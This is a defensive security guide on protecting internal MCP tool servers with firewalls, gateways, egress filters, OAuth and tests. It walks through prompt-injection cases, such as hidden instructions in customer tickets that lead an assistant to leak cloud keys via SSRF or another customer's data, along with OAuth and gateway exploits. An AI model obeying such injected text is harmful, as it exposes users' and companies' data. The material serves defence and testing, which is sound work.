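The third step moves the server into a segment, a part of the network behind its own firewall. The NSA suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data, so server B belongs with other systems that hold customer records, separate from a weather server. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical network without proper segments, where an attacker takes over a scheduling component that a support agent uses, then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A firewall between segments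 doesn't filter traffic between two machines in the same segment, so `tickets-01` also needs the rules in its own operating system.

The fourth step is to put an MCP gateway in front of server B. Clients connect to the gateway, and only the gateway connects to the server. Both connections should use encryption, even though they stay inside the company. TrendAI warns that anyone who intercepts unencrypted MCP traffic can alter a tool's output as well as read it, and considers this a greater risk on company premises than in the cloud.

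The last step is egress filtering, which limits the addresses the server can contact. Server B needs to contact only its database. For servers that need outside services, the NSA recommends a filtering proxy, such as Squid or tinyproxy, that permits specific URLs and access methods. The firewall must also block all other outbound traffic, because a program can ignore its proxy settings.

These are the resulting rules:

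| From | To | Port | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support laptops, 10.20.1.0/24 | Gateway, 10.20.5.10 | 443 | Allow |
| Gateway | Server B, 10.20.6.14 | 8443 | Allow |
| Server B | Ticket database, 10.20.7.20 | 5432 | Allow |
| Anything else | Server B | Any | Refuse and log |
| Server B | Anything else | Any | Refuse and log |

The firewall allows replies on connections it has already permitted, so replies don't need separate rules. The rule set also needs entries for administration, updates and log collection. DNS lookups need care because a program can smuggle data out in the names it looks up. Server B can avoid these lookups if its settings contain the database's IP address.

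### Testing the rules

A firewall rule can look correct but have no effect, for example because a rule above it allows the same traffic. Each restriction therefore needs a test.

| Test | Run it from | Request | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection from outside | A rented machine on the internet | Port scan of all the company's public addresses, IPv4 and IPv6 | Neither server B nor the gateway replies |
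| Connection from the wrong segment | A laptop in the accounts department | `nc -vz -w 5 10.20.6.14 8443` | No connection; the firewall logs the attempt |
| Outbound request to a forbidden address | `tickets-01` | `nc -vz -w 5 1.1.1.1 443` | No connection; the firewall logs the attempt |
| Permitted connection, as a control | The gateway | `nc -vz -w 5 10.20.6.14 8443` | Connection succeeds |

Without the control, a crashed server would pass the first two tests. The outbound test uses a numeric address because a failed name lookup would look like a working filter. It should also run under server B's own account, or inside its container, since the operating system can apply different rules to different programs.

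### What a gateway can enforce

A firewall works with machines and ports, so it can't let a laptop search tickets while stopping it from editing them. A gateway can, because each request under the July 2026 version of MCP names its operation in the headers:

```text
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: search_tickets
```

For server B, the gateway could allow `server/discover`, `tools/list` and calls to `search_tickets` from any permitted client. It could allow calls to `edit_ticket` only from staff laptops, not from a machine that runs unattended agents overnight, and refuse all other requests. The gateway has to decrypt the connection to apply these rules, because encryption covers the headers too.

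A server can also choose arguments to be copied into headers. *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a rule that limits each customer to ten database queries per minute and allows test machines none in a certain region. Such a rule used to require a gateway that could find the arguments inside each message, and in Körbächer's experience most companies never wrote one.

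These rules work only if the server rejects any request whose headers and body disagree. The current Model Context Protocol requires the server to answer such a request with status 400, and the error code is -32020. But server B's inventory record lists version 2025-11-25, which has no such requirement, so a caller could name `search_tickets` in the header and edit a ticket through the body.

Each request also carries its protocol version in a header. The protocol's designers recommend that gateways refuse requests where this header is missing or gives an older version. Körbächer suggests instead sending these requests through a slower path that reads the body. The support team has to either upgrade server B or use the slower path for it.

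The client supplies the version number in the header, and it may be wrong, so the team should test the upgraded server directly. The team can send a request whose header names `search_tickets` but whose body calls `edit_ticket` on a ticket that doesn't exist. A correct server returns the mismatch error. If the reply is "no such ticket", the server has acted on the body, and anyone can bypass the gateway's rule.

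Header rules have other limits:

- **Encoded values.** Clients encode arguments that contain characters such as the "ã" in "São Paulo", so a gateway has to decode them before comparing. A hostile client could also encode an ordinary word to slip past a rule that blocks it. A rule that allows only listed values would refuse the encoded word, which makes it the safer kind.
- **Free text.** If a tool runs database queries, the header shows the tool's name but not whether the query reads records or deletes them. Only the database account's permissions can reliably prevent deletion.
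- **Unverified claims.** A model or a malicious client chooses the argument values. The protocol therefore forbids treating a customer number in a header as proof that the caller may see that customer's data.

### The gateway as a weak point

The NSA judged MCP-aware proxies immature in May 2026, before the new headers took effect. Its concern was the inspection of tool output for hidden instructions, and it still applies to products that try to recognise prompt injection in the text of customer tickets. Filtering by tool name is much simpler. According to the Model Context Protocol, all widely used load balancers, including NGINX and HAProxy, can route on HTTP headers, so a company can do this filtering with software it has run for years.

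A gateway is also an attractive target, because an attacker who controls it can call every server behind it and alter every result. Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in the KEV Catalog Was an Authentication Check* (2026) reports that attackers have already exploited a flaw in the LiteLLM gateway, and that CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on 2 September 2026. Körbächer warns that the July version lets gateways store tool lists and reuse them for many clients, so one altered tool description can reach every client until the stored copy expires.

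The company can reduce the damage by keeping the database password on server B and off the gateway. It should also limit the gateway's administration page to administrators' machines and filter the gateway's outbound traffic.

With a single server and two tools, the company may not need a gateway. It could run a second copy of server B that offers only `search_tickets` and uses a read-only database account, then use the firewall to control which machines can reach each copy. A gateway becomes more useful as the number of servers grows, because it lets the company manage the rules and logs in one place.

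### How request forgery gets around the firewall

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is a flaw that lets a caller make a server send requests to addresses the caller can't reach. Tool servers are prone to it because many fetch web pages or files from a URL that the model supplies. The security company Bishop Fox lists content retrieval among the most common functions of tool servers.

Suppose the support team adds a tool named `fetch_attachment`, which downloads files that customers link to, and opens the egress filter so that it works. If `tickets-01` is a cloud machine, an attacker could then proceed like this:

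1. The attacker submits a ticket with a hidden instruction to fetch an attachment from `http://169.254.169.254/`, followed by the path to the machine's credentials.
2. An employee's assistant reads the ticket, follows the instruction and calls `fetch_attachment` with that URL.
3. Server B sends the request. At this address, cloud providers run a metadata service, which gives a machine information about itself and often temporary keys to the company's cloud account. The service answers because the request comes from the machine.
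4. Server B returns the keys to the model, and the hidden instruction tells the agent to paste them into its reply to the customer.

The attacker never connected to server B, so the inbound rules had nothing to block.

Refusing that one address in the tool's code is not enough. Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, describes two ways around such a check. One is DNS rebinding, which can also let a web page reach a local server. The attacker supplies a domain name that resolves to a harmless address when the server checks it and to the metadata service when the server connects. The other is to supply a permitted URL that redirects to the forbidden address. Syed's draft, which has no official standing, requires servers to check the numeric address when they connect and to repeat the check for every redirect.

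According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases cleaned up the caller's input but then followed redirects without checking where they led. Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10 for severity.

It was one of five similar cases in an October news report, Stanciuc's *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (2026). The other four were at the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate DINUM and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched content. One checked the domain against an approved list, but the other fetched any URL. Five US federal servers, including one for veterans' claims, still had open findings.

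Syed Anas Mohiuddin, who wrote the draft, made all these reports. In May he had argued that the flaw was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code would each produce it. The five cases support him, but they don't show how common the flaw is, because Stanciuc doesn't say how many servers he examined without finding it. Google's advisory confirms its own case and credits him, but much of the detail about the others rests on his account.

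Even servers that check addresses can get the check wrong. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026), published on 2 December, describes an SSRF flaw, scored 9.2, in mcp-fetch-server. It is in `validateUrl` and `validateResolvedIp`, functions whose names suggest they are meant to prevent this attack. OffSeq knows of no exploitation, and version 1.2.0 fixes the flaw.

For this reason, Syed also recommends egress limits in the operating system or container, independent of the server's own code. A rule on `tickets-01` itself can block requests to the metadata service, which the cloud platform answers before they reach the firewall between segments. The company should add the service's address, 169.254.169.254, to its outbound tests, since a blocked connection to an internet address doesn't show that this one is blocked too.

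On Amazon's cloud, the company can also turn off the older metadata service, IMDSv1, as the security blog Elusive Thoughts (2026) advises. IMDSv1 answers any simple request, while its successor requires a token, and most SSRF flaws don't let an attacker make the separate request needed to get one. A network filter also doesn't cover requests that server B sends through the loopback address to other programs on `tickets-01`. Running server B in a container with its own network settings prevents those requests from reaching the other programs.

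### Tunnels that publish an internal server

A firewall that blocks incoming connections usually still allows outgoing ones, and a tunnel uses an outgoing connection to let outsiders in. A program inside the network connects to a tunnel provider, which assigns it a public web address and sends visitors' requests back through the open connection. A developer can set up a tunnel in a minute to show a colleague some work, then forget it is running.

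Censys found a server named `mac-bridge`, apparently on somebody's laptop, at an address belonging to the VPN service Tailscale. The server advertised a full command shell, AppleScript (which can control Mac applications) and access to the clipboard. Tailscale normally connects only a customer's own devices, but one of its options publishes a local service to the internet, and the owner had probably enabled that option.

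OX Security reports in *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026) that 0.45% of 5,095 hostnames in public MCP registries, or about 23, used consumer tunnels, mainly ngrok. People list servers in a registry so that others can find them. A forgotten tunnel to an internal server wouldn't be listed, so this count is weak evidence of how many companies have one.

Server B's egress rules would stop a tunnel program on `tickets-01` but not one on a support laptop, which is allowed to reach both the gateway and the web. The company therefore has to block tunnel services on laptops too, and use its endpoint software to look for programs such as `ngrok` and `cloudflared`. A port scan of the company's own addresses won't find a tunnel, because the public address belongs to the tunnel provider.

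### How hosted agents reach private servers

Assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT run in their providers' clouds, so they can't connect to a server at a private address such as 10.20.6.14. One solution is to give the server a public address and accept connections only from the provider's address range. The server still needs authentication, because the provider's other customers may send requests from the same range.

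Anthropic and OpenAI both offer their own tunnels, which don't require an open inbound port or a public address for the server. The details in the table come from Anthropic and from OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound connection | `cloudflared` keeps a connection open on port 7844 | `tunnel-client` repeatedly asks `api.openai.com` for work on port 443 |
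| Who can send requests | Claude only | OpenAI products in the organisations and workspaces linked to the tunnel |
| What the tunnel can reach | Servers the customer lists, by default only at private addresses | The server address or stdio command the customer sets |
| Availability | Research preview for Enterprise customers, on request | Needs tunnel permissions in the customer's organisation |

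These tunnels are much safer than a consumer tunnel because strangers can't send requests to them, but they still add a route into the network. Anthropic warns that its tunnel doesn't authenticate to the servers behind it, so each server should require a login. An attacker who stole the tunnel's token and one of its private keys could impersonate the customer's proxy and read the requests, including login tokens. Anthropic's preview also depends on Cloudflare, which carries the traffic encrypted and can't read it.

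OpenAI's instructions for its *Secure MCP Tunnel client* (2026) recommend using the client when "Security will not approve a new inbound firewall rule". That should worry a security team, because the tunnel delivers the same requests the team refused to let in. Decisions about tunnels should be made by whoever decides on inbound rules.

OpenAI's tunnel is also hard to block by address, because it connects through `api.openai.com`, which a company that uses OpenAI's models already allows. OpenAI lets people link tunnels to personal accounts, so an employee could connect an internal server to a personal account. The tunnel's requests use paths that begin with `/v1/tunnel/`, so a web gateway that decrypts traffic can block them from every machine except the approved one.

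The approved machine should be able to reach only the MCP gateway and the provider. Calls from the hosted agent then pass through the same tool rules as calls from a laptop. The company should log these calls at the gateway because ChatGPT's compliance logs omit individual tunnel requests, although OpenAI does log uses of the app. Anthropic's tunnel needs a different outside test because its hostnames accept connections only from Claude, so a failed `curl` request doesn't show what Claude can reach.

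Another option is to run part of the agent inside the network. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes running the agent's tools in a sandbox on the customer's infrastructure. According to OpenAI, its Agents API can connect to a private server from an environment the customer hosts. In both cases the provider still runs the model, so the ticket text that the model reads leaves the company.

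### Whether an internal network is protection enough

Keeping a server off the internet puts it out of reach of most potential attackers. TrendAI advises against broad exposure even for servers that require authentication, because attackers eventually try to abuse anything public. An internal server can also be given a longer deadline for fixing a flaw. It still needs other protection, though server B's developers evidently assumed otherwise.

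One old objection, which applies to any internal system, is that the firewall rule identifies a laptop rather than the person or program using it. Malware on one support laptop therefore gets the same access to server B as the employee. Requiring each caller to authenticate makes it harder for malware to get that access.

The other objection is specific to agents. Server B is internal, but customers write the tickets in it. Suppose one ticket contains a hidden instruction to look up another customer's address and add it to the reply. The assistant reads the ticket with `search_tickets`, looks up the address with a second search, and writes the reply with `edit_ticket`. If customers can read replies to their tickets, the data has left the company, and each of the network controls has worked as designed:

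| Control | Why it lets the calls through |
|---|---|
| Firewall | They come from a support laptop |
| Gateway | Both tools are permitted, and the headers match the bodies |
| Egress filter | Server B contacts only its database |

Researchers have demonstrated similar attacks on real products. Censys describes one from May 2025, in which the security company Invariant Labs planted instructions in a public GitHub issue (a comment thread). An agent that read the issue through the GitHub MCP server then revealed information about the user's private repositories. Adversa AI, a security vendor, mentions a more recent demonstration on Microsoft's Azure DevOps server, in which an attacker hijacked a code-review agent to run pipelines in other projects and copy out wiki pages. Neither demonstration involved getting past a company firewall, but they show that an agent can follow a stranger's instructions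 in places the stranger can't access, and this works the same way behind a firewall.

Restricting a server to an internal network protects it well against strangers who connect directly, but does little against those who write text that an agent reads. The restriction comes closest to being enough when the agent reads only internal sources, which means no email, web pages or customer tickets.

Segmentation can still help if it covers agents as well as servers. An assistant that connects to both a web-search server and server B joins two segments that the firewall keeps apart. The company could instead run the assistant that handles customer data on a virtual machine with no general web access, and use a separate assistant for web research. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend putting high-risk agents in their own domains.

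For server B, the company must also separate reading from writing, because the dangerous text is in the tickets. It can let the assistant search freely but require an employee to read the full reply before approving each `edit_ticket` call. Unattended agents would get only `search_tickets`, with access to one customer's tickets at a time. An injected instruction could still distort an agent's summary, but the agent would have no other customer's data to reveal.

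## Requiring authentication

Even behind its firewall, server B can't identify which employee or program sent a request. Server C can't distinguish its callers either, because they all use one key. Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. About two in five of the public servers that Zhou and colleagues confirmed have neither.

### Options for servers B and C

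| Method | What the caller presents | What the server learns | How to cut off one caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared key | A secret that every caller has | Only that the caller has the key | Replace the key for everyone |
| Mutual TLS | A certificate, with proof of its private key | Which machine or program is calling | Revoke its certificate |
| OAuth | A token limited to one server and certain actions | Which user and client, and what they may do | Revoke the user's approval |
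| Company sign-in | An OAuth token that depends on the company login | Which employee is calling | Disable the employee's account |

A shared key is the easiest to set up, but operators can't tell from the server's logs who made a call. Some operators never change the default key. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* reports that Wiz scanned 3,074 public installations of the LiteLLM gateway in February 2026 and found 294 that accepted the default master key, `sk-1234`. Of those, 191 required no authentication.

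In an ordinary encrypted web connection, only the server proves its identity with a certificate. With mutual TLS, the client does so too. The client never sends its private key, so an attacker who reads the traffic or the logs gets nothing reusable. Mutual TLS suits the connection between the gateway and server B, where only one program should ever connect. It works less well for people, because a certificate on a laptop identifies the laptop rather than the person using it.

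With OAuth, a separate program called the authorisation server logs the user in and issues a token. The tool server's operator can run an authorisation server or use the company's identity provider. The identity provider is the better choice for internal servers because the company's rules on passwords, second factors and departing staff then cover those servers too.

Employees should sign in to servers B and C through the identity provider, and the gateway should connect to server B over mutual TLS. Until server C supports this, each person and program needs a separate key. An agent that runs overnight has nobody to log in for it, so it needs its own identity with narrower permissions.

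### The OAuth flow for server B

Suppose an employee's assistant connects to server B for the first time, directly rather than through the gateway. Under the current Model Context Protocol, the connection goes like this:

1. The client sends a request without a token. Server B refuses with status 401. A header in the reply gives the address of a document about the server and the permission, or scope, that the request needs:

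   ```text
   HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
   WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
     resource_metadata="https://tickets.internal:8443/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
     scope="tickets:read"
   ```

2. The client downloads the document, which lists the authorisation servers that server B accepts. It picks one and downloads that server's metadata, which includes its name (the issuer) and the addresses for logging in and getting tokens.
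3. The client needs an ID at the authorisation server. An administrator may have registered one in advance. Otherwise the client can use a web address as its ID, and the authorisation server downloads a description of the client from that address. This is a Client ID Metadata Document. An older method, Dynamic Client Registration, lets any client register itself on the spot. The July 2026 version deprecates it but keeps it for older authorisation servers.
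4. The client creates a random secret and opens the login page in the employee's browser. The link contains a hash of the secret, the address of server B and the scope.
5. The employee logs in and approves the request. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code.
6. The client checks which authorisation server sent the code, then exchanges the code and the secret for an access token. The secret stops anyone who intercepted the code from exchanging it. This protection is called PKCE.
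7. The client repeats its first request with the token in the `Authorization` header, and does the same with every later request. It may not put the token in a web address, where logs would record it.

Decoded, the token might look like this:

```json
{"iss": "https://login.example.com",
 "sub": "maria.k",
 "aud": "https://tickets.internal:8443/mcp",
 "scope": "tickets:read",
 "exp": 1796378400}
```

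Server B has to check four things in a token before it runs a tool. The signature must be valid, which shows that the authorisation server issued the token and that nobody has changed it. The expiry time, `exp`, must be in the future, and the audience, `aud`, must be server B's address. If any of these three checks fails, the server returns 401. The scope must also cover the requested action, and if it doesn't, the server returns 403. Some authorisation servers issue random strings instead of readable tokens, and the tool server then has to check each one with the authorisation server.

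If the assistant later calls `edit_ticket` with its `tickets:read` token, the server returns a 403 that lists the missing scope. The client can then send the employee back to the login page to approve that scope. A client acting for itself, such as the overnight agent, may stop instead.

### Why a server must not pass tokens on

Suppose the support team adds a tool to server B that reports bugs to an outside issue tracker. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids server B from forwarding the employee's token to the tracker, though that would be the quickest way to build the tool. Server B has to get a separate token from the tracker's authorisation server.

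The ticket server can forward a token to the issue tracker only if one of the two services accepts a token meant for the other. A token stolen from the ticket server then also gives access to the issue tracker, and a compromised ticket server can impersonate every employee who has connected to it. TinyFish adds that the tracker may rely on the ticket server to have validated the token. Rate limits and audit trails also stop working, because nobody can tell which program made a call.

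The gateway in front of server B has the same problem. The employee's client gets a token for the gateway's address, so the gateway must not forward that token. Instead, the gateway can get a second token for server B that still identifies the employee, or it can authenticate with its mutual TLS certificate alone. If it uses only the certificate, only the gateway's logs show which employee made the call.

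Some gateways forward tokens deliberately. LiteLLM's *MCP OAuth Passthrough* describes a mode where the client gets its token directly from the final server's authorisation server and the gateway relays it unchanged. The token's audience is correct, which avoids the main danger, but the gateway makes no check of its own. LiteLLM's *MCP OAuth* describes another mode, where the gateway checks the caller and forwards a separate token for the tool server. This mode is better for server C because the gateway can still apply spending and rate limits to each caller.

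A gateway can also become a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its authority. Suppose server C uses one client ID at the issue tracker for all its users, and the tracker has stored an employee's approval of server C from last month. An attacker registers a client with server C, gives their own website as the return address, and sends the employee a link. When the employee opens it, the tracker skips the approval page because of the stored approval, and server C sends a login code to the attacker's website. To prevent this, a gateway must ask the user to approve each self-registered client before it contacts the outside service.

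### Checking the issuer

The July 2026 version also addresses mix-up attacks, in which a client sends a code from an honest authorisation server to a dishonest one. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* explains that MCP is prone to them because one client may connect to a dozen tool servers, each with its own authorisation server that the client discovers at runtime.

An attack could start when an employee connects to a malicious tool server. The client contacts the attacker's authorisation server, which redirects the browser to the company's real login page. The employee logs in, and the client receives a genuine code. The client still associates this login with the attacker's authorisation server, so it sends the code there. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the client sends the PKCE secret along with the code.

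The client now has to record the expected issuer before it opens the browser. When the code comes back with an `iss` value, the client compares that value with its record, character for character, and stops if they differ. In the attack above, the record contains the attacker's issuer and the reply contains the company's, so the client never sends the code.

This works only if the authorisation server includes `iss`, which the protocol recommends but doesn't yet require. If the value is missing, the client rejects the reply only when the server's metadata indicates that `iss` is supported. A company can check its own identity provider by confirming that `authorization_response_iss_parameter_supported` is `true` in the provider's metadata.

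*MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec* describes a change that ties a client's credentials more closely to the authorisation server that issued them. A client that registered with the company's identity provider shouldn't present the credentials it received to another authorisation server, even if a tool server's metadata changes to point to that server.

### Enterprise-Managed Authorization

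In the ordinary flow, each employee approves each server on a separate page, and the company has no part in the decision. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional extension to the protocol, moves the decision to the company's identity provider. It came out on 18 June 2026, according to Raj's *MCP Server Authentication in 2026*.

The employee signs in to the client once with the company account. When the client needs a tool server, it requests a signed statement from the identity provider that this employee may use that server. The identity provider issues or refuses the statement according to the company's policy. The client exchanges the statement for an ordinary access token at the tool server's authorisation server. The tool server then performs the same four checks as before.

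This puts the approved list for remote servers in the system that already handles employees joining and leaving. The client, the identity provider and the tool server's authorisation server all have to support the extension, so a company should confirm that they do before relying on it. The extension also doesn't block other logins that a server accepts, so an employee could still connect with a personal account unless the client's own approved list prevents it.

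### A study of 119 OAuth servers

OAuth protects a server only if its operator implements the checks correctly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 public MCP servers that use OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server.

The researchers used Copilot in VS Code as the client and recorded its traffic with Burp Suite, a program for inspecting and altering web requests. Their plugin grouped the messages belonging to each login and looked for missing protections. It then sent altered requests, for example with an unknown client ID, a false return address or a code the client had already used. The researchers inspected the approval pages themselves, because a program can't easily judge what a page shows its user. The plugin raised 379 alerts, and the researchers rejected 54 of them after checking by hand. They used their own accounts and stopped before taking over anyone else's.

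The nine types of flaw fall into four categories:

| Category | Flaw | Servers (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Client registration | Anyone can register a client with any return address | 114 |
| Client registration | The server accepts client IDs that nobody registered | 12 |
| Delegated login to an outside service | PKCE protects the first login but not the second | 12 |
| Delegated login to an outside service | An attacker can change a return address stored in the login request | 7 |
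| Clients on users' own machines | PKCE is optional, or the server accepts a weak form | 81 |
| Clients on users' own machines | The approval page doesn't show where the code will go | 72 |
| Common OAuth mistakes | The server accepts a return address that differs from the registered one | 28 |
| Common OAuth mistakes | A used code works again | 6 |
| Common OAuth mistakes | The value that links a reply to its request is missing or predictable | 3 |

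The two registration flaws affected 115 servers, or 96.6%. The counts in the last column add up to 335, ten more than the published total. The study doesn't explain the difference, which is too small to change the conclusions.

All 119 tested servers had a flaw, but that is probably not true of OAuth servers in general because of how the researchers chose the sample. They tested only servers that let clients register themselves, because they couldn't automate tests that needed manual registration. Of the 2,428 servers that use OAuth, 1,118 allowed self-registration. The researchers dropped 316 of these because strict enterprise access controls blocked testing, so the sample is missing the better-protected servers.

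An attack using the most common type of flaw, which accounts for seven of the study's nine CVEs, also needs a victim's help. One server with this flaw (CVE-2026-26390) gave coding agents access to a company's error-monitoring data. An attacker could register a client with the attacker's website as its return address, then send an employee the login link. If the employee approved the request, the authorization code went to the attacker, who could exchange it for a token and take over the session.

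PKCE protects codes from logins that the real client started. It wouldn't have stopped that attack, because the attacker starts the login and therefore knows the secret. An attentive employee might notice a strange return address, but 72 of the 119 servers didn't show it. Zhou and colleagues also describe a document server (CVE-2025-69898) that accepted a false return address and didn't require PKCE. The false return address was probably the main flaw, because an attacker who writes the whole login link can include a hash of their own secret. Zhou and colleagues, however, treat the missing PKCE as a necessary part of the attack.

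Server B can avoid the most common flaw. The company knows which clients its staff use, so it can register them in advance and turn off self-registration. Its authorisation server should also refuse any login without PKCE, accept only exact matches for return addresses, and show the return address on the approval page. A public server that has to accept unfamiliar clients can't register them all in advance, so Zhou and colleagues recommend Client ID Metadata Documents for such servers. One weakness of these documents is that many clients receive their authorisation codes at an address on the user's own machine, where another program can pose as the client.

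### How LiteLLM accepted invented tokens

A server can also have a working check and then ignore its result, as happened in CVE-2026-59822, the LiteLLM flaw that CISA added to its catalog in September.

LiteLLM's MCP endpoint used one header for two purposes. A caller could put a LiteLLM key in it, or an OAuth token meant for a tool server behind the gateway. LiteLLM can't validate another service's token, so its developers added a fallback. Corgea, a security vendor, reproduces the code, which worked roughly like this:

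```text
check the token as a LiteLLM key
if the check fails:
    continue with an empty user record
```

Invented tokens and genuine OAuth tokens both failed the check, and the request continued in both cases. The vendor's advisory, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3479* (2026) reproduces, confirms that an attacker could list and call the gateway's tools and reach the services connected to them. NVD's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8 and lists every version before 1.84.0 as affected.

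Version 1.84.0 allows the fallback only if every tool server the request addresses uses OAuth. Otherwise it refuses the request. An invented token can therefore still pass through the gateway to an OAuth server. The patch relies on that server to reject the token, so the company has to test the servers behind the gateway too.

According to MITRE's CVE record, *LiteLLM* (2026), CISA recorded no known exploitation on 9 July, the day after publication, but noted that attackers could automate the attack. CISA had evidence of attacks by 2 September, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

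Wiz found the flaw and later saw attackers send the token `x` to its decoy gateways. The request reproduced in Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* is for a list of models and doesn't use an MCP address. A gateway with no master key would also answer that request, because such a gateway accepts any token, according to Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel*. The attackers may have been looking for either weakness. CISA's listing is stronger evidence that attackers used the flaw Wiz found.

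A version check alone could have passed a vulnerable server. NVD's *CVE-2026-12773* describes a weakness in the same part of LiteLLM but lists only versions up to 1.59.8. A scanner using only that record would have passed version 1.83, even though it accepted any token. Sending an invented token would have revealed the problem in seconds.

### How a web address bypassed Kestra's login

Kestra is an open-source program that runs automated workflows. It has one public address, ending in `/configs`, that needs no login. NVD's *CVE-2026-49869* (2026) reports that Kestra's login check skipped every address with that ending.

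This would have been harmless if Kestra's developers had chosen all the addresses. But callers can choose the last part of many of them, as INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53576* (2026) explains in its entry on the same filter. For example, Kestra groups workflows under names, and each name becomes part of an address:

| Address | Login check before the fix |
|---|---|
| `/api/v1/main/flows/support` | Required |
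| `/api/v1/main/flows/configs` | Skipped |

A flaw in Kestra let anyone who picked the name `configs` create and run a workflow without logging in. Kestra's workflows can contain shell scripts, so an attacker could run any command with full rights inside the container that executes them. Versions 1.0.45 and 1.3.21 fix the flaw, which CISA listed on the same day as LiteLLM's.

Kestra would have passed a test that only sent a request without a password to an ordinary address. A team testing its own server should therefore look up which addresses are public and try requesting similar ones without a password.

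### Tests for the login check

These tests work for server B once it uses OAuth. The team should start with a request that succeeds, then change only the token. Otherwise the server may reject the request for an unrelated reason, such as a missing header, and appear to pass.

| Token | Request | Correct result | What another result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, with enough scope (control) | `tools/list` | Success | The other tests prove nothing |
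| None | `tools/list` | 401 | Authentication is off |
| Invented, such as `x` | `tools/list` | 401 | The server ignores a failed check |
| Valid, then edited to add `tickets:write` | `tools/list` | 401 | The server doesn't check the signature |
| Expired | `tools/list` | 401 | The server doesn't check the expiry time |
| Valid for another server | `tools/list` | 401 | The server doesn't check the audience |
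| Valid, with only `tickets:read` | `edit_ticket` on a ticket that doesn't exist | 403 | The server doesn't check the scope |

In the last test, the reply "no such ticket" is a failure, because it shows that the server ran the tool. For the audience test, the team should first confirm that the token works at the other server, because an invalid token would be rejected even if the server under test didn't check the audience. The expired token should likewise be one that worked an hour earlier.

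The team should repeat the tests with `server/discover` and a harmless `tools/call`, since a server may require authentication for only some methods. It should also test every address the program answers on, including any old SSE endpoint and the administration page. Requests to server B should come from the gateway's machine, because the firewall blocks requests from anywhere else before they can test authentication.

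Server C still uses keys, so its tests differ. The team should try connecting with no key, an invented key, the product's default key and the company's previous key. The server should refuse all four. The team should run these tests against each tool server behind the gateway and repeat them after every upgrade or change of settings.

### Credentials the server holds

Authentication controls who may use server B, but the server also holds its own password for the ticket database. Server C holds far more credentials. According to Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM*, an attacker on a LiteLLM machine finds the administrator's key, the database password, the keys for every model provider, and the key that decrypts all the credentials stored in the database.

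The usual advice is to keep such secrets out of configuration files and code and store them in a secrets manager, a service that releases them only to approved programs. This protects against a leaked file or a copied backup, but not against an attacker who controls the running program. In Wiz's decoys, attackers read LiteLLM's master key from the memory of the running process instead of searching the disk for it.

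Attackers may not need to run code. Zenity Labs describes an attempt to misuse LiteLLM's connection test, which checks whether a model provider responds. The attacker's request gives the attacker's address as the provider and the name of LiteLLM's master-key setting as the credential. LiteLLM looks up the setting and sends the real key to the attacker. On a gateway with no master key, the same method can expose other secrets. Egress filtering would block the connection if it allowed the gateway to contact only its real model providers.

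Since a determined attacker may get the secret anyway, the company should limit what it can do and how long it works. The database account for server B needs access to the ticket tables and nothing else. Some secrets managers can create a database password that expires after an hour. For credentials that have to last longer, the company can change them on a schedule without interrupting the service:

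1. Create a second credential with the same permissions.
2. Give it to the server and restart the server if necessary.
3. Confirm in the database's logs that the server is using the new one.
4. Revoke the old credential, then try to log in with it and confirm that the database refuses.

People often replace a credential without revoking the old one, which keeps working for anyone who stole it. After a suspected break-in, the company should revoke the old credential first, even though this interrupts service. If the attacker could have reached the key that decrypts LiteLLM's stored credentials, the company has to replace all of those credentials.

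Access tokens should expire quickly, so many clients also receive a refresh token, which they can exchange for a new access token without another login. The protocol requires authorisation servers to replace refresh tokens regularly for clients that can't keep a long-term secret, such as most programs on laptops. The server can then detect a theft if the thief and the real client both try to use the same refresh token.

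Shared keys cause a further problem when a gateway stores tokens for its users. LiteLLM stores each user's tokens for outside services under the user ID of the key that made the call. If all of server C's callers use one key, they also share a user ID, and the gateway could use one employee's issue tracker login for all of them. Zhou and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues, who found that MCP servers commonly reuse a stored login regardless of who is calling.

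### What a valid token can't prevent

Neither authentication nor the firewall stops a hidden instruction in a customer's ticket. When the assistant follows the instruction, its request carries a correctly signed token with the right audience and scope, even though the employee never wanted the call.

Authentication helps when the attacker has to reach the agent directly. Wiz's decoys included agent programs such as Flowise and Node-RED. Attackers sent them prompts designed to make the agent run a command that contacted an address the attacker was watching, which showed whether the agent had obeyed. Some of these sessions ended with cryptocurrency-mining software running on the decoy. Requiring a login would have kept these attackers out.

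OAuth scopes are too broad to solve this. `tickets:write` lets the assistant edit any ticket, even if the employee wants a reply to only one. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization* argues that a separate policy has to determine whether each call should run. For server B, such a policy could allow `edit_ticket` only for the ticket the employee has open. The server has to get that ticket's number from the ticketing system, because an injected instruction could change any number the model supplies.

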